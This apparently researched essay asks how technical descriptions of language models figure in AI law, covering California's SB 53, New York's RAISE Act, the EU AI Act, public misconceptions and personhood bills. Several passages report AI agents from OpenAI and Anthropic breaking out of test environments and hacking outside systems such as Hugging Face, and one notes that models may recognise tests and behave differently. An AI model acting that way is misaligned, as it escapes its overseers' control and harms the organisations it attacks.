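# Should accurate technical descriptions of AI models shape legislation and oversight?

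## What is a technical description of a language model, and where does the law use one?

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and act as an assistant or agent. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Since 2024 the European Union and several American states have passed laws that apply to such models or to the products that companies build on them. These laws need technical descriptions of what they govern, such as what counts as a model, which models are dangerous, and what a developer can find out by testing. A description can be wrong when the legislature votes on it, or it can be right then and out of date two years later.

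### How a language model works

Text enters the network as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The network takes a sequence of tokens and computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. After "The court held that the", the word "defendant" might get a probability of 0.2 and "giraffe" a probability near zero. The network computes these probabilities through a very long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts and that determine the result. New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), part of the state's new law on advanced models, describes a weight as a number that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs", which an engineer could accept as written.

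A program sets the weights through training. In the first stage, pretraining, it runs the network over a very large body of text and compares the prediction at each position with the token that actually follows. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token. The penalty is about 0.1 if p was 0.9 and 4.6 if p was 0.01. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

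In later training, developers show the model examples of good answers, then let it produce its own, score them (using human raters, other models or automatic checks) and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The model still outputs probabilities over tokens, but these no longer estimate how an average web page would continue. Developers design the training process, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms the network has learned from it.

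To produce an answer, a program picks one token at random according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore get different answers, and a single transcript is one sample from a distribution of possible answers. The weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, and the conversation changes them only if the company later uses it for training.

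### The model and the product

A customer uses more than a set of weights. The company usually puts its own instructions before the user's question. It may add retrieval, which is software that searches the web or a document collection and pastes what it finds into the model's input. It may also add tools, which let the model's output trigger a calculation, an email or a purchase, and filters that block some outputs. A company can change any of these overnight without changing the weights, and two companies can build a legal research service and a companion chatbot on the same model. *Regulating Large Language Models* (Friedl and Nicholas, 2024), a report on a July 2023 roundtable of 27 scholars and advocates, divides the supply chain into five layers: data, computing power, the model, hosting and the final application. Different firms can occupy each layer.

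Legal definitions often blur the distinction between a model and a product. California's SB 53, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. This is close to the EU's definition of an AI *system*, and it fits a complete chatbot as well as the weights inside one. But the distinction matters elsewhere in the statute, because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. Whoever applies that exclusion will have to determine whether the failure lay in the model or in the software around it, and the statute's definition of a model gives them little help.

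### Three kinds of description, and three everyday pictures

Design facts are facts about how a model was made, such as its size, its training data and its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). A developer can often state them before anyone has run the finished model, and an outsider with access to the records can check them. They aren't enough to establish what the model can do, because its abilities come from training and nobody wrote them into the design.

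Behavioural evidence is what a model does in tests or in use, observed from outside. It bears on capability (what the model can do when testers try hard to get it to) and propensity (what it tends to do without being pushed). Success in a test is strong evidence that a model has a capability. Failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, since the testers may not have tried hard enough or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently.

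A mechanistic description explains the internal computation that produces a behaviour. Researchers test it by altering something inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the description predicts. In principle this is the most useful kind of description, because it would extend to cases that nobody has tested. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as the ability to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. In January 2025 they judged that the field was still a long way from most of its goals. A correct description of one mechanism also doesn't rule out a second mechanism that produces the same behaviour in a different way.

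Most people, lawmakers included, work with simpler pictures than these. One is the database. There is something in it, since a model's weights can encode particular passages of its training data closely enough for someone to get them out again, but the weights contain no table of records in which to look up an entry or correct it. Another is autocomplete, which is accurate about the form of the output and about pretraining. It leaves out the later training, and it is silent on how much computation good prediction takes. (Predicting the last line of a detective story well may require working out who did it.)

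The third picture treats a language model as a mind. Sharkey and colleagues argue that people and models often solve problems differently, though they grant that models' humanlike writing makes it tempting to assume a similar process. A model one hundredth the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, beats humans at predicting the next token. A small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, used a Fourier transform, a method from wave analysis, where a person would carry. These examples weaken the inference from humanlike text to a humanlike process, but they leave open whether models have beliefs or intentions in some less human sense.

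### An invented court case

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for a precedent, and it gives a correctly formatted citation and a quotation from a case that doesn't exist. What should the law require, and who should have to comply?

A language model can make up a case name token by token without any stored record of such a case, and it may produce a different name the next time. A duty to correct or delete false entries suits a database, but here there may be no entry to correct or delete.

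If the chatbot is autocomplete, the lawyer should not have relied on it, and a warning label is enough. One participant at the roundtable took roughly this view, recalling earlier panics over Wikipedia and Google and expecting people to learn the limits of language models. Others replied that people don't always know they are dealing with a model, and that someone who knows the general limits may not know the specific ones in medicine or hiring. Requiring only a label also places no duty on a vendor who could have connected the chatbot to a law library.

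If the chatbot is a mind, then perhaps it lied, and its intent should matter in law. A prohibition on lying applies only if the speaker believes that the case doesn't exist and asserts that it does. The transcript alone can't establish that belief.

The design facts suggest different duties. The roundtable's technical speaker attributed false output to wrong training data, outdated training data, and "hallucination", in which the model generates realistic text from statistical patterns with no grounding in fact. If the product had no access to law reports, the legislature might require the vendor to disclose this or add retrieval. Neither duty includes an error rate, though, and a model with retrieval can still misreport a real judgment.

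Measuring how often a product invents cases requires behavioural evidence. Suppose testers put 1,000 legal questions to the product, check every citation and find an invented case in 40 answers. The rate is 4 per cent, give or take a little over one percentage point. The law can then require vendors to run such tests, publish the rate or keep it below a ceiling. The rate applies only to that product, with the same instructions and retrieval, on similar questions, so it matters a good deal who chose the questions.

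A mechanistic description would suggest a different duty. For example, researchers might find an internal signal that is strong when a name appeared in the model's training data and weak when it didn't, and find that forcing the signal up makes the model fabricate more often. A regulator could then require the developer to monitor the signal and withhold citations when it is weak. Writing this requirement into a statute based on one model would be rash, because the next model may have no such signal.

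Another duty, requiring the vendor to look up each case before displaying it, needs only a very basic description of the product and none of the model's internal workings. Participants at the roundtable were generally more interested in sector-specific measures of this kind than in broad "truthfulness obligations". They thought rules that dictate standards for identifying misinformation would face First Amendment problems in the United States.

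### Where descriptions enter the law

Most of the examples come from three laws. The EU's AI Act, which dates from July 2024 and was amended in 2026, regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's summary, *AI Act* (2025). Most of its rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but those for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, start in December 2027 and August 2028.

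California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The National Law Review reports that it took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions to follow a year later. State officials have since recommended binding standards, independent testing and emergency shutdown powers. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out these proposals, which are not yet law.

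New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its current text, from the New York State Senate, replaces the Act's first version and has nearly the same definitions and duties as SB 53. The Act also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). Registration has already opened, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

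The law most obviously uses technical descriptions in statutory definitions. Both states define a "foundation model" by its training on a broad data set, its design for general output and its adaptability to many tasks. The first two are design facts, while a model has to demonstrate adaptability in use. A technically accurate definition can still exclude events that people expected it to cover. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI agents broke containment in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that the state said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that injures nobody therefore does not qualify under this part of the definition, however alarming the agents' behaviour,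 although the definition has other parts.

Thresholds determine which models or firms a law covers. Both states set the threshold for a "frontier model" at more than 10^26 operations of training compute, including later fine-tuning, and reserve the heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Compute is an easily measured proxy for danger, and how well it tracks danger is contested. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update the definitions so that they "accurately reflect technological developments". The Department must also consider whether a developer can tell in advance that it falls under the law, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are separate from accuracy, and a more accurate definition may not meet them. On signing,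 the Governor of California (2025) presented this as a yearly review of "the law", but the text lists only the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, which leaves out "critical safety incident".

Testing duties also require behavioural evidence. Large developers in both states choose their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but must explain how they set and assess them. When they release a new frontier model, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) and SB 53 also require them to publish summaries of the assessments and results and say how far outside evaluators took part. California has passed laws to credential and register auditors, but *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that, as of mid-November 2026, none required a developer to undergo an audit.

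Legislators can also leave the description to engineers, through technical standards. Under the EU Act, a high-risk system or general-purpose model that conforms to an officially published "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards on high-risk systems, and by October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. The European Parliament briefing lists the missing standards as one reason the high-risk rules were postponed. The European Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers of those models to a code of practice, which does not give them a presumption of compliance.

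Courts also use technical descriptions to find facts, usually about one model and one event. A court may have to decide whether the model materially contributed to the harm or the fault lay in the retrieval software. It may also have to decide whether a developer's public statement about catastrophic risk was materially false, or was made in good faith and reasonable at the time. A judge can hear opposing experts and needs an answer only for the case at hand. A mechanistic finding too fragile for a statute might therefore be usable as evidence, provided that it concerns the model in dispute.

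Some of these laws also exist partly to produce better descriptions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may entrench ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose what they know and giving government bodies the means to check it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favours starting with mandatory disclosure, on the ground that AI moves too quickly for detailed rules to keep up.

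People disagree about which technical descriptions are good enough for which legal purposes. A count of arithmetic operations might be a sensible way to decide who must file a safety report, but be of almost no help to a court deciding who should pay when a model does harm.

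## What do the public and lawmakers get wrong about language models?

*An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reports that more than two dozen members of Congress and state governors told the news site Axios that they never or rarely used AI. The interviews took place in September 2026, when Congress was under pressure to regulate it. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no". Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, didn't think he had ever used it. The count covers only politicians who talked to reporters, so it can't be used to estimate the share of Congress that avoids AI. Some members use it a great deal. Representative Don Beyer, who is 76, went back to school for a master's degree in machine learning.

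Pallone later argued, through a spokesperson, that nobody has to take heroin to know that the government should regulate it. Senator Tim Kaine made a milder argument, saying that he has read a lot about AI and trusts his own judgment more than the technology. Some colleagues were appalled. One unnamed House Democrat thought that anyone overseeing AI must use it regularly, while Senator Jim Banks claimed only that experience helps.

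Pallone is right that legislators can regulate things they have never tried. With heroin, they can rely on decades of medical evidence about a drug that stays the same. Language models change every few months, so while Pallone may not need to talk to a chatbot, he needs a current account of what chatbots do, and Congress has few technical staff to give him one.

Regular use doesn't guarantee understanding either. The only AI tool Kaine knows at all well summarises email chains and often gets them wrong. Anyone who judged the best models by that tool would rate them far too low. In *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, an Axios column published six days before the interviews, VandeHei and Allen (2026) called the technology underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory. A legislator who uses a chatbot every day learns how well it works now but not much about where the technology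 is heading.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a more systematic survey, but it covers a lower level of government and the data are several years old. The respondents were elected county, municipal and township officials, 524 in spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in spring 2023, after it. Asked whether they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, 52 per cent said no and 30 per cent said yes. Most (57 per cent) thought it unlikely that they would have to make such decisions in the next few years. These answers measure confidence, which is a poor guide to knowledge, and officials who admit to being uninformed may ask better questions than those who wrongly feel well informed.

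### How people think a chatbot produces an answer

Most Americans now have a general idea of what AI is. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Forty-eight per cent had heard a lot about AI, up from 26 per cent in 2022. When Pew asked what technology AI first brought to mind, 29 per cent named chatbots and only 8 per cent named robots or science fiction. About half didn't use chatbots.

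People know much less about how chatbots work than about what they do. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic-aligned think tank, and the firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Punya Mishra, who writes about education and technology, reanalysed their data in the blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026). Eighty-six per cent knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. But when asked what a chatbot does when it responds, 45 per cent said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21 per cent said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 per cent said a human writes each answer. Only 28 per cent chose the answer the pollsters counted as correct, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned.

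Regular users did no better, with 27 per cent choosing word prediction and 44 per cent choosing the database. They did do better on a question about how AI learns to write. Among all respondents, 39 per cent knew that it read huge amounts of text, while 33 per cent thought programmers had written down the rules. So regular use goes with knowing some facts about models but not others, which weakens the case for making it a qualification for oversight.

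Some of the "wrong" answers deserve partial credit. A chatbot with retrieval does look things up before it answers, although the model still composes the reply. The poll also counted about half the public as not knowing about hallucination, but the question partly tested vocabulary, and someone who doesn't know the term can still know from experience that chatbots make things up. Twenty-one per cent thought the word meant that "the AI creates images in its mind", and 18 per cent thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the system.

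Beliefs about AI consciousness are harder to mark right or wrong. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers on whether and when AI systems will have subjective experience. The researchers who ran it also asked who should determine whether a system has such experience, and how. An engineer can check the database theory, so nobody would need to ask this about it. The New York Sun's *Anthropic CEO Suggests AI Model May Be Conscious Amid Growing Public Distrust* reports that the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading developer, thinks its model might be conscious. He may be wrong, and he has a product to sell, but a voter who agrees with him hasn't made the same sort of mistake as one who believes that a human types the answers.

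The same problem arises with intelligence. Rainie (2025), in *Close encounters of the AI kind*, found that 49 per cent of US users of language models thought the models were smarter than themselves. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025), which ran the survey, put some questions to only half the sample, about 250 people, and the margin of error for those questions was at least seven points. "Smarter" also has no fixed meaning here. A user may be thinking of general knowledge, where anyone would compare poorly with a model, or of practical judgment, where the comparison is much less clear.

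### Agreement about the present, disagreement about 2030

The public does rather better in polls about what AI can do. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put mostly the same questions to US adults and to staff at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to a Korean summary by PyTorchKR, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), they surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel and 1,334 employees in August 2026. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

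Staff and US adults largely agreed about what AI can do now but disagreed about what it will be able to do by 2030. Ninety-one per cent of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 per cent of US workers.

The 39 per cent figure excludes adults who answered "don't know", as between 12 and 21 per cent did on each question. Counting them as not expecting the discovery lowers the share to between 31 and 34 per cent. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. PyTorchKR reports that the figure had risen to 44 per cent when the pollsters repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults.

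We can't assume the staff's answers are correct. They see new models early and use them all day, which helps them forecast, but they also chose to work at a company whose prospects depend on rapid progress. Nobody can check either group's forecasts until 2030, and a legislature that has to act before then can't tell whose forecasts are right by asking which group knows more about AI today.

Together with the Searchlight poll, these results suggest that many people have a fair idea of what chatbots can do but a poor idea of how they work, though the samples are different and a year apart. Not knowing how chatbots work hardly matters for a legislator voting on a limit on how often they invent court cases, but it does matter for one voting on a duty to delete false entries.

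### Overestimates and underestimates

People who believe that a chatbot looks up exact answers overestimate its reliability. A legislature that made this mistake might let a benefits office act on a model's output without requiring an official to check it.

Other beliefs underestimate models. Some people think a chatbot follows a prewritten script, but a script would not easily explain how OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face in 2026. If chatbots did follow scripts, a company could read the script before release, and there would be little reason to make developers test for unexpected behaviour or report it. People who think programmers wrote a model's rules make a related mistake when they expect an inspector to find the offending rule and order the company to remove it, because nobody wrote one.

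People who think of a language model as a database can overestimate and underestimate it at the same time. They may trust a false citation because it seems to come from a record, and also assume that the model can't write a working program that appears nowhere in its training data. Telling them to be "more sceptical" about AI would help with the first mistake but make the second worse.

### When the correction is wrong

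In March 2023 Senator Chris Murphy wrote on Twitter that "ChatGPT taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He said that nobody had programmed it to learn the subject, and that it "decided to teach itself" and then made its knowledge available to anyone who asked. He warned that something was coming and that "we aren't ready". Gizmodo (2023) reported that AI researchers reacted fiercely. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Murphy that "Every sentence is incorrect" and that his description was dangerously misinformed.

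Some of the sentences were certainly incorrect. ChatGPT didn't decide to learn anything, because OpenAI chose the training text and ran the program that adjusted the weights. Nor did ChatGPT make its knowledge available. OpenAI did that by giving the public an interface for asking it questions, as the linguist Emily Bender pointed out to Gizmodo. This matters for law because saying that a model "decided" to do something is a convenient way to blame it for a company's decision. Bender mainly called on the government to clarify who is accountable for ChatGPT's output.

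But Murphy was roughly right that nobody programmed the chemistry in. OpenAI's engineers didn't write rules for balancing equations, and the ability came from training on text. Two years later, a third of Americans got this point wrong, thinking programmers had written the rules for how AI writes. And "we aren't ready" is a political judgment, which a computer scientist can dispute but can't correct as a factual error. Murphy complained that the researchers were "terminology shaming" policymakers, and he defended his premise, which his critics never really answered, that handing so many human functions to AI could be disastrous.

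The critics' own description has held up less well than Murphy's warning. Bender told Gizmodo that these systems mimic human communication and do not "actually understand the language much less reason". Whether models understand depends on the meaning of the word. If understanding requires conscious experience, behavioural tests can't settle the question. If it means using language correctly in unfamiliar situations and drawing sound inferences, models in 2026 often do so, though they sometimes fail in strange ways. The claim that they don't reason is harder to defend, because by late 2026 AI models had found proofs and counterexamples that settled long-open problems in mathematics, and it would be odd to say this took no reasoning.

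Lists of myths have the same problem. *Beyond the Hype*, a post on Springer Nature's Research Communities site, sets out ten misconceptions about language models. It is undated but cites sources accessed in September 2025. Several of its corrections are sound, including that a model's size is a poor measure of its capability and that models don't recall facts perfectly. But the first and third corrections seem to conflict. The first is that models lack any "semantic model of the world" and work by pattern recognition and interpolation. The third is that models are more than advanced autocomplete, because abilities such as step-by-step reasoning arise from their "complex internal representations". If the first is right, it is hard to see what those representations could represent.

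The claim about interpolation also goes further than the evidence. The small network trained on modular addition learned a general method for computing the answer, which is more than filling gaps between memorised examples. One toy network doesn't prove that a large model has a picture of the world, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a system trained on examples can only interpolate between them.

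In the tenth correction, the author says that models can't formulate novel research hypotheses, design robust experiments or exercise scientific judgment. The mathematical results are evidence against the first of these claims, since searching for a proof involves guessing intermediate steps and testing them. They show much less about whether models can design a clinical trial. Usage figures don't settle that either. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions, but scientists can use a tool heavily while making all the judgments themselves.

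In *The pitfalls of impression-based tech policy analysis*, an opinion piece in The Hill from about early 2024, Vincent Carchidi objects that analysts turn their personal impressions of AI into assumptions about its future. His complaint is fair, and he was right that hallucination was a stubborn problem. But he makes the same kind of error when he cites the faults of Sora, OpenAI's then-new video generator, to dismiss the idea that adding images and video would lead to reliable systems. The faults of a first release can't show what later ones will do.

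A reader who comes across the claim "Models cannot reason" cannot tell whether it has stopped being true. A dated measurement, such as "In tests last month, this product invented a case in 4 per cent of its answers", is less quotable, but a legislator who finds it in an old briefing will know to ask for the new figure.

### Do beliefs about models change the policies people support?

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, found that Americans who scored high on its knowledge questions called more strongly for regulation than those who scored low. Like the low scorers, frequent users and self-described experts supported regulation but favored giving companies more freedom. A Republican senator similarly told Otterbein et al. that inexperience with AI had contributed to colleagues' knee-jerk negative reaction.

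These findings are all correlations. People who worry about AI may read more about it and so score higher, and people who like it may use it more. Education or political interest could drive both knowledge and support for regulation. The campaign group's finding suits its cause, which is a reason to check which facts its questions tested, but not to dismiss the result.

The survey of local officials gives some reason to doubt that beliefs about AI are the main influence on support for regulating it. Democrats and Republicans had similar views on most of the risks and benefits that Hatz and colleagues asked about, yet in 2023, 84 per cent of the Democrats and 68 per cent of the Republicans supported government regulation. Party evidently matters a good deal too. Support among all officials had risen from 56 to 74 per cent in a year, with the largest gain among Republicans. ChatGPT's release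 between the two waves of the survey is the obvious explanation, but the researchers couldn't rule out other influences. The rise also doesn't show that officials understood the technology better, since they may only have become more aware of it.

Separating these explanations requires an experiment. Researchers would give a random half of a sample an accurate account of, say, how a chatbot produces a citation, give the other half something irrelevant, and then ask both halves which laws they support. They would need to check that the account had changed what people believed, and ask again some weeks later. They should also ask about particular remedies, such as a duty to correct false entries or to check citations before displaying them, because someone who stops thinking of a language model as a database might support regulation as strongly as before but want a different rule.

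## Which laws and bills rest on a mistaken or outdated picture?

When a legal text contains a misconception about AI, anyone can compare the text with the technology. But some provisions that look ignorant now were sensible when legislators wrote them, and some that critics call ignorant may be deliberate.

### What counts as AI

Definitions of AI in research and policy differed well before ChatGPT. For *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020) surveyed AI researchers in 2019 and compared their definitions with those in policy documents. They distinguished definitions that compare machines with people from those about reasoning correctly or achieving set goals. Only 18 of the 98 researchers in the first survey wrote a definition, and 72 per cent of those 18 did not compare machines with people. In a second survey, 65 per cent of 86 researchers chose a definition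 without that comparison as the best of four examples. The team then read 40 policy documents. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it, and 57 per cent of the definitions in the others compared AI with human thought or behaviour.

A law that defines AI by its likeness to people can miss simple systems that greatly affect people. Eighty per cent of the researchers in the first survey agreed that automated licence plate readers are AI, and 74 per cent agreed about software that compares faces with police booking photos. Earlier research found that municipal employees didn't classify either as AI. If those employees had to list their city's AI systems under a new law, they would probably leave out licence plate readers, which can lead police to stop drivers.

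The study is weaker evidence about legislation than its title suggests. It examined ethics and policy guidelines, some by companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI, and none of its counts cover statutes. The two camps also overlap in the definitions they use. Its example of a human-comparison definition came from the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, and its example of a goal-based one came from the European Commission.

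The study has also become dated. Krafft and colleagues thought that definitions comparing AI to humans applied mainly to hypothetical future technologies, but products that write and converse like people are now common. They recommended a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on which AI systems "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Essays and pictures are none of these, although a lawyer could argue that a chatbot makes predictions because it predicts every token. The definition needed revision within about four years. The OECD added "content" to the list in 2023, and legislators have done the same in their own bills, as Wang and Barocas (2025) note in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*.

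In *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, Williams and Winters (2025) object that people use "AI" for everything from ChatGPT to spam filters and Google Maps. Williams and Winters, who work for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Consumer Federation of America, would call all of these "automated systems" and would have each bill name a particular technology, setting or harm. Their examples include a ban on chatbots conducting therapy and a requirement to test automated decision systems for accuracy and bias before sale.

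Williams and Winters say themselves, though, that none of that year's "AI bills" regulated everything that people call AI, so their complaint is mainly about the debate. When every bill is an "AI bill", a rule about rent-setting software gets treated as a vote on technological progress, and opponents can say that it threatens a cure for cancer. Precise labels would help, but they are hard to get right. Williams and Winters themselves list ShotSpotter under "predictive policing", although it uses microphones to detect gunshots that have already happened.

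Drafters have a good reason to define AI broadly, because companies can redesign or relabel a product to escape a narrow definition. A broad definition does little harm if the duties in the law are narrow. The EU's AI Act, for example, defines AI systems broadly but imposes heavy duties on only some uses. A broad definition causes trouble when a duty applies to every system it covers but makes sense for only some of them.

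### Electronic persons and non-sentient machines

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually creating a legal status for robots, under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution's other options included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

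The Parliament was worried that a robot which learned from experience might cause damage that no court could trace to a manufacturer, owner or user. In 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics replied in an open letter. They thought the proposal overestimated what even the best robots could do, and blamed a "robot perception distorted by Science-Fiction". They also objected on legal grounds. A company can be a legal person because people act for it and answer for it, but an electronic person might have nobody, not even its manufacturer, to answer for it.

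The legal objection is now more convincing than the technical one. Robots were clumsy in 2017, but AI agents in 2026 can carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, so the Parliament's worry about unpredictable behaviour now seems more realistic. It still doesn't follow that the agent should pay. An agent has only the money someone gives it, and a company could give it very little and have it take risks. By October 2020 the Parliament had changed its mind and stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

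Several American states have moved to rule out legal personhood for AI in advance. A 2024 Utah law bars government bodies from granting legal personhood to AI, land, plants or bodies of water. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient under state law. It would also stop them from marrying, owning property or serving as company officers, and would hold people and companies responsible for harm the systems cause.

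No accepted test can establish whether an AI system is sentient, so the Ohio bill's declaration on sentience can't rest on a technical finding. The rest of the bill doesn't need the declaration, because legal personhood doesn't depend on the capacity to feel. Companies and a river in New Zealand are legal persons, but dogs, which presumably feel a good deal, are not. A legislature can therefore deny AI personhood and make companies pay for the harm AI causes without deciding whether AI has experiences.

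The drafters could answer that the declaration is a legal fiction meant to stop defendants from blaming the machine. That is a sensible aim, but the clauses on responsibility already achieve it. The declaration mostly adds the risk that someone will later cite it as evidence about AI, although it shows only how legislators voted.

### Audits made for systems with one job

Before ChatGPT, most AI legislation concerned predictive systems, which estimate a particular outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. Wang and Barocas explain why these systems are relatively easy to audit. The developer withholds some past cases with known outcomes from training, and an auditor runs the model on them and counts its mistakes. It is clear what to test because the model predicts only one thing, and the withheld cases are the kind of input it will receive in use. Another auditor with the same data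 should get the same result.

A general-purpose language model has no single job to test. Evaluators can give it questions on law, arithmetic or bias, but Wang and Barocas argue that the scores are often only loosely related to performance in real work. A change in the instructions or further training by a customer can alter the result.

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, shows the difficulty. It requires a yearly independent bias audit of hiring tools that issue "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation". The auditor compares selection rates between groups. If a tool passes 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 24 divided by 40, or 0.6. This method suits tools that score every applicant.

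Suppose a recruiter pastes 200 CVs into a chatbot and asks for a paragraph on each. A paragraph may not be a "simplified output", and there is no selection rate until the recruiter reads the paragraphs and decides whom to interview. Another recruiter who words the request differently may get quite different paragraphs. Auditors could find no bias in the underlying model and still learn very little about either recruiter's shortlist. It would be unfair to blame the city council, which described the tools that employers were buying in 2021. The audit still makes sense for those tools, and for a chatbot that an employer has set up to score every applicant in the same way.

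Wang and Barocas apply the same criticism to California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm". They object that harm also depends on users, the surrounding software and the organisation that adopts the model, so developers who assess only the model may miss it.

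Wang and Barocas are right about harms such as unfair hiring, but their objection is weaker for the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent. If testers can get a model to give effective help with making a biological weapon, they have learned something important about the model, whatever product it later goes into. Wang and Barocas accept that the risk of catastrophe can justify rules about the technology. SB 1047's drafters asked about capability, which is the part of the problem that model tests assess best.

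In American liability law, the "component parts doctrine" makes the supplier of a part liable for an injury only if the part was defective, if fitting it into the product made it defective, or if the supplier was substantially involved in fitting it. The doctrine assumes that a court can still tell the part from the product. Wang and Barocas overstate the difficulty of doing this for AI when they argue that once a second company has adapted a model, nobody can separate its contribution from the original. The original weights usually still exist, and an expert can run the same request through both versions. If only the adapted model gives the dangerous answer, that is good evidence that the adaptation introduced the fault. The comparison will be expensive, and in some cases both versions will fail, but courts often divide blame on weaker evidence.

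### Risk before release

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, developers were typically testing programs that classified images or produced text for the tester to read, so a bad result had no effect outside the laboratory.

An agent under test can do harm before anyone sells it, because testers give it tools and sometimes an internet connection. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Reuters, following Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies.

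The exclusion gives the companies a partial argument. It covers only what happens before release, so it shouldn't protect later tests of a model already on sale. It also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. That definition describes a planned trial. An agent that got out of a simulation it was supposed to stay in doesn't fit well as either a simulated test or a planned real-world trial. The Commission could rely instead on the separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must assess and reduce systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of the model, as well as from its sale or use. A court may have to decide how that duty fits with an exclusion for development.

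The research exclusion has a reasonable purpose. The AI Act is largely a product safety law, and such laws usually apply when a product reaches the market. Without the exclusion, a doctoral student could face a heavy compliance burden to train a small model. Excluded research must still obey other EU law, and hacking was already illegal before the Act. A narrower exclusion could still protect the student. It might, for example, stop applying when a highly capable agent has access to systems outside the developer's control.

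California's SB 53 requires large developers to address catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, but the state concluded that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold. Legislators can correctly understand when risk begins and still list too few harms.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, rests on nearly the opposite assumption, that the danger begins with what a system could become. A company could violate the act without releasing anything.

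The bill's definition of superintelligence changed during the month. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the definition in the bill as introduced requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Under both versions, a system also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

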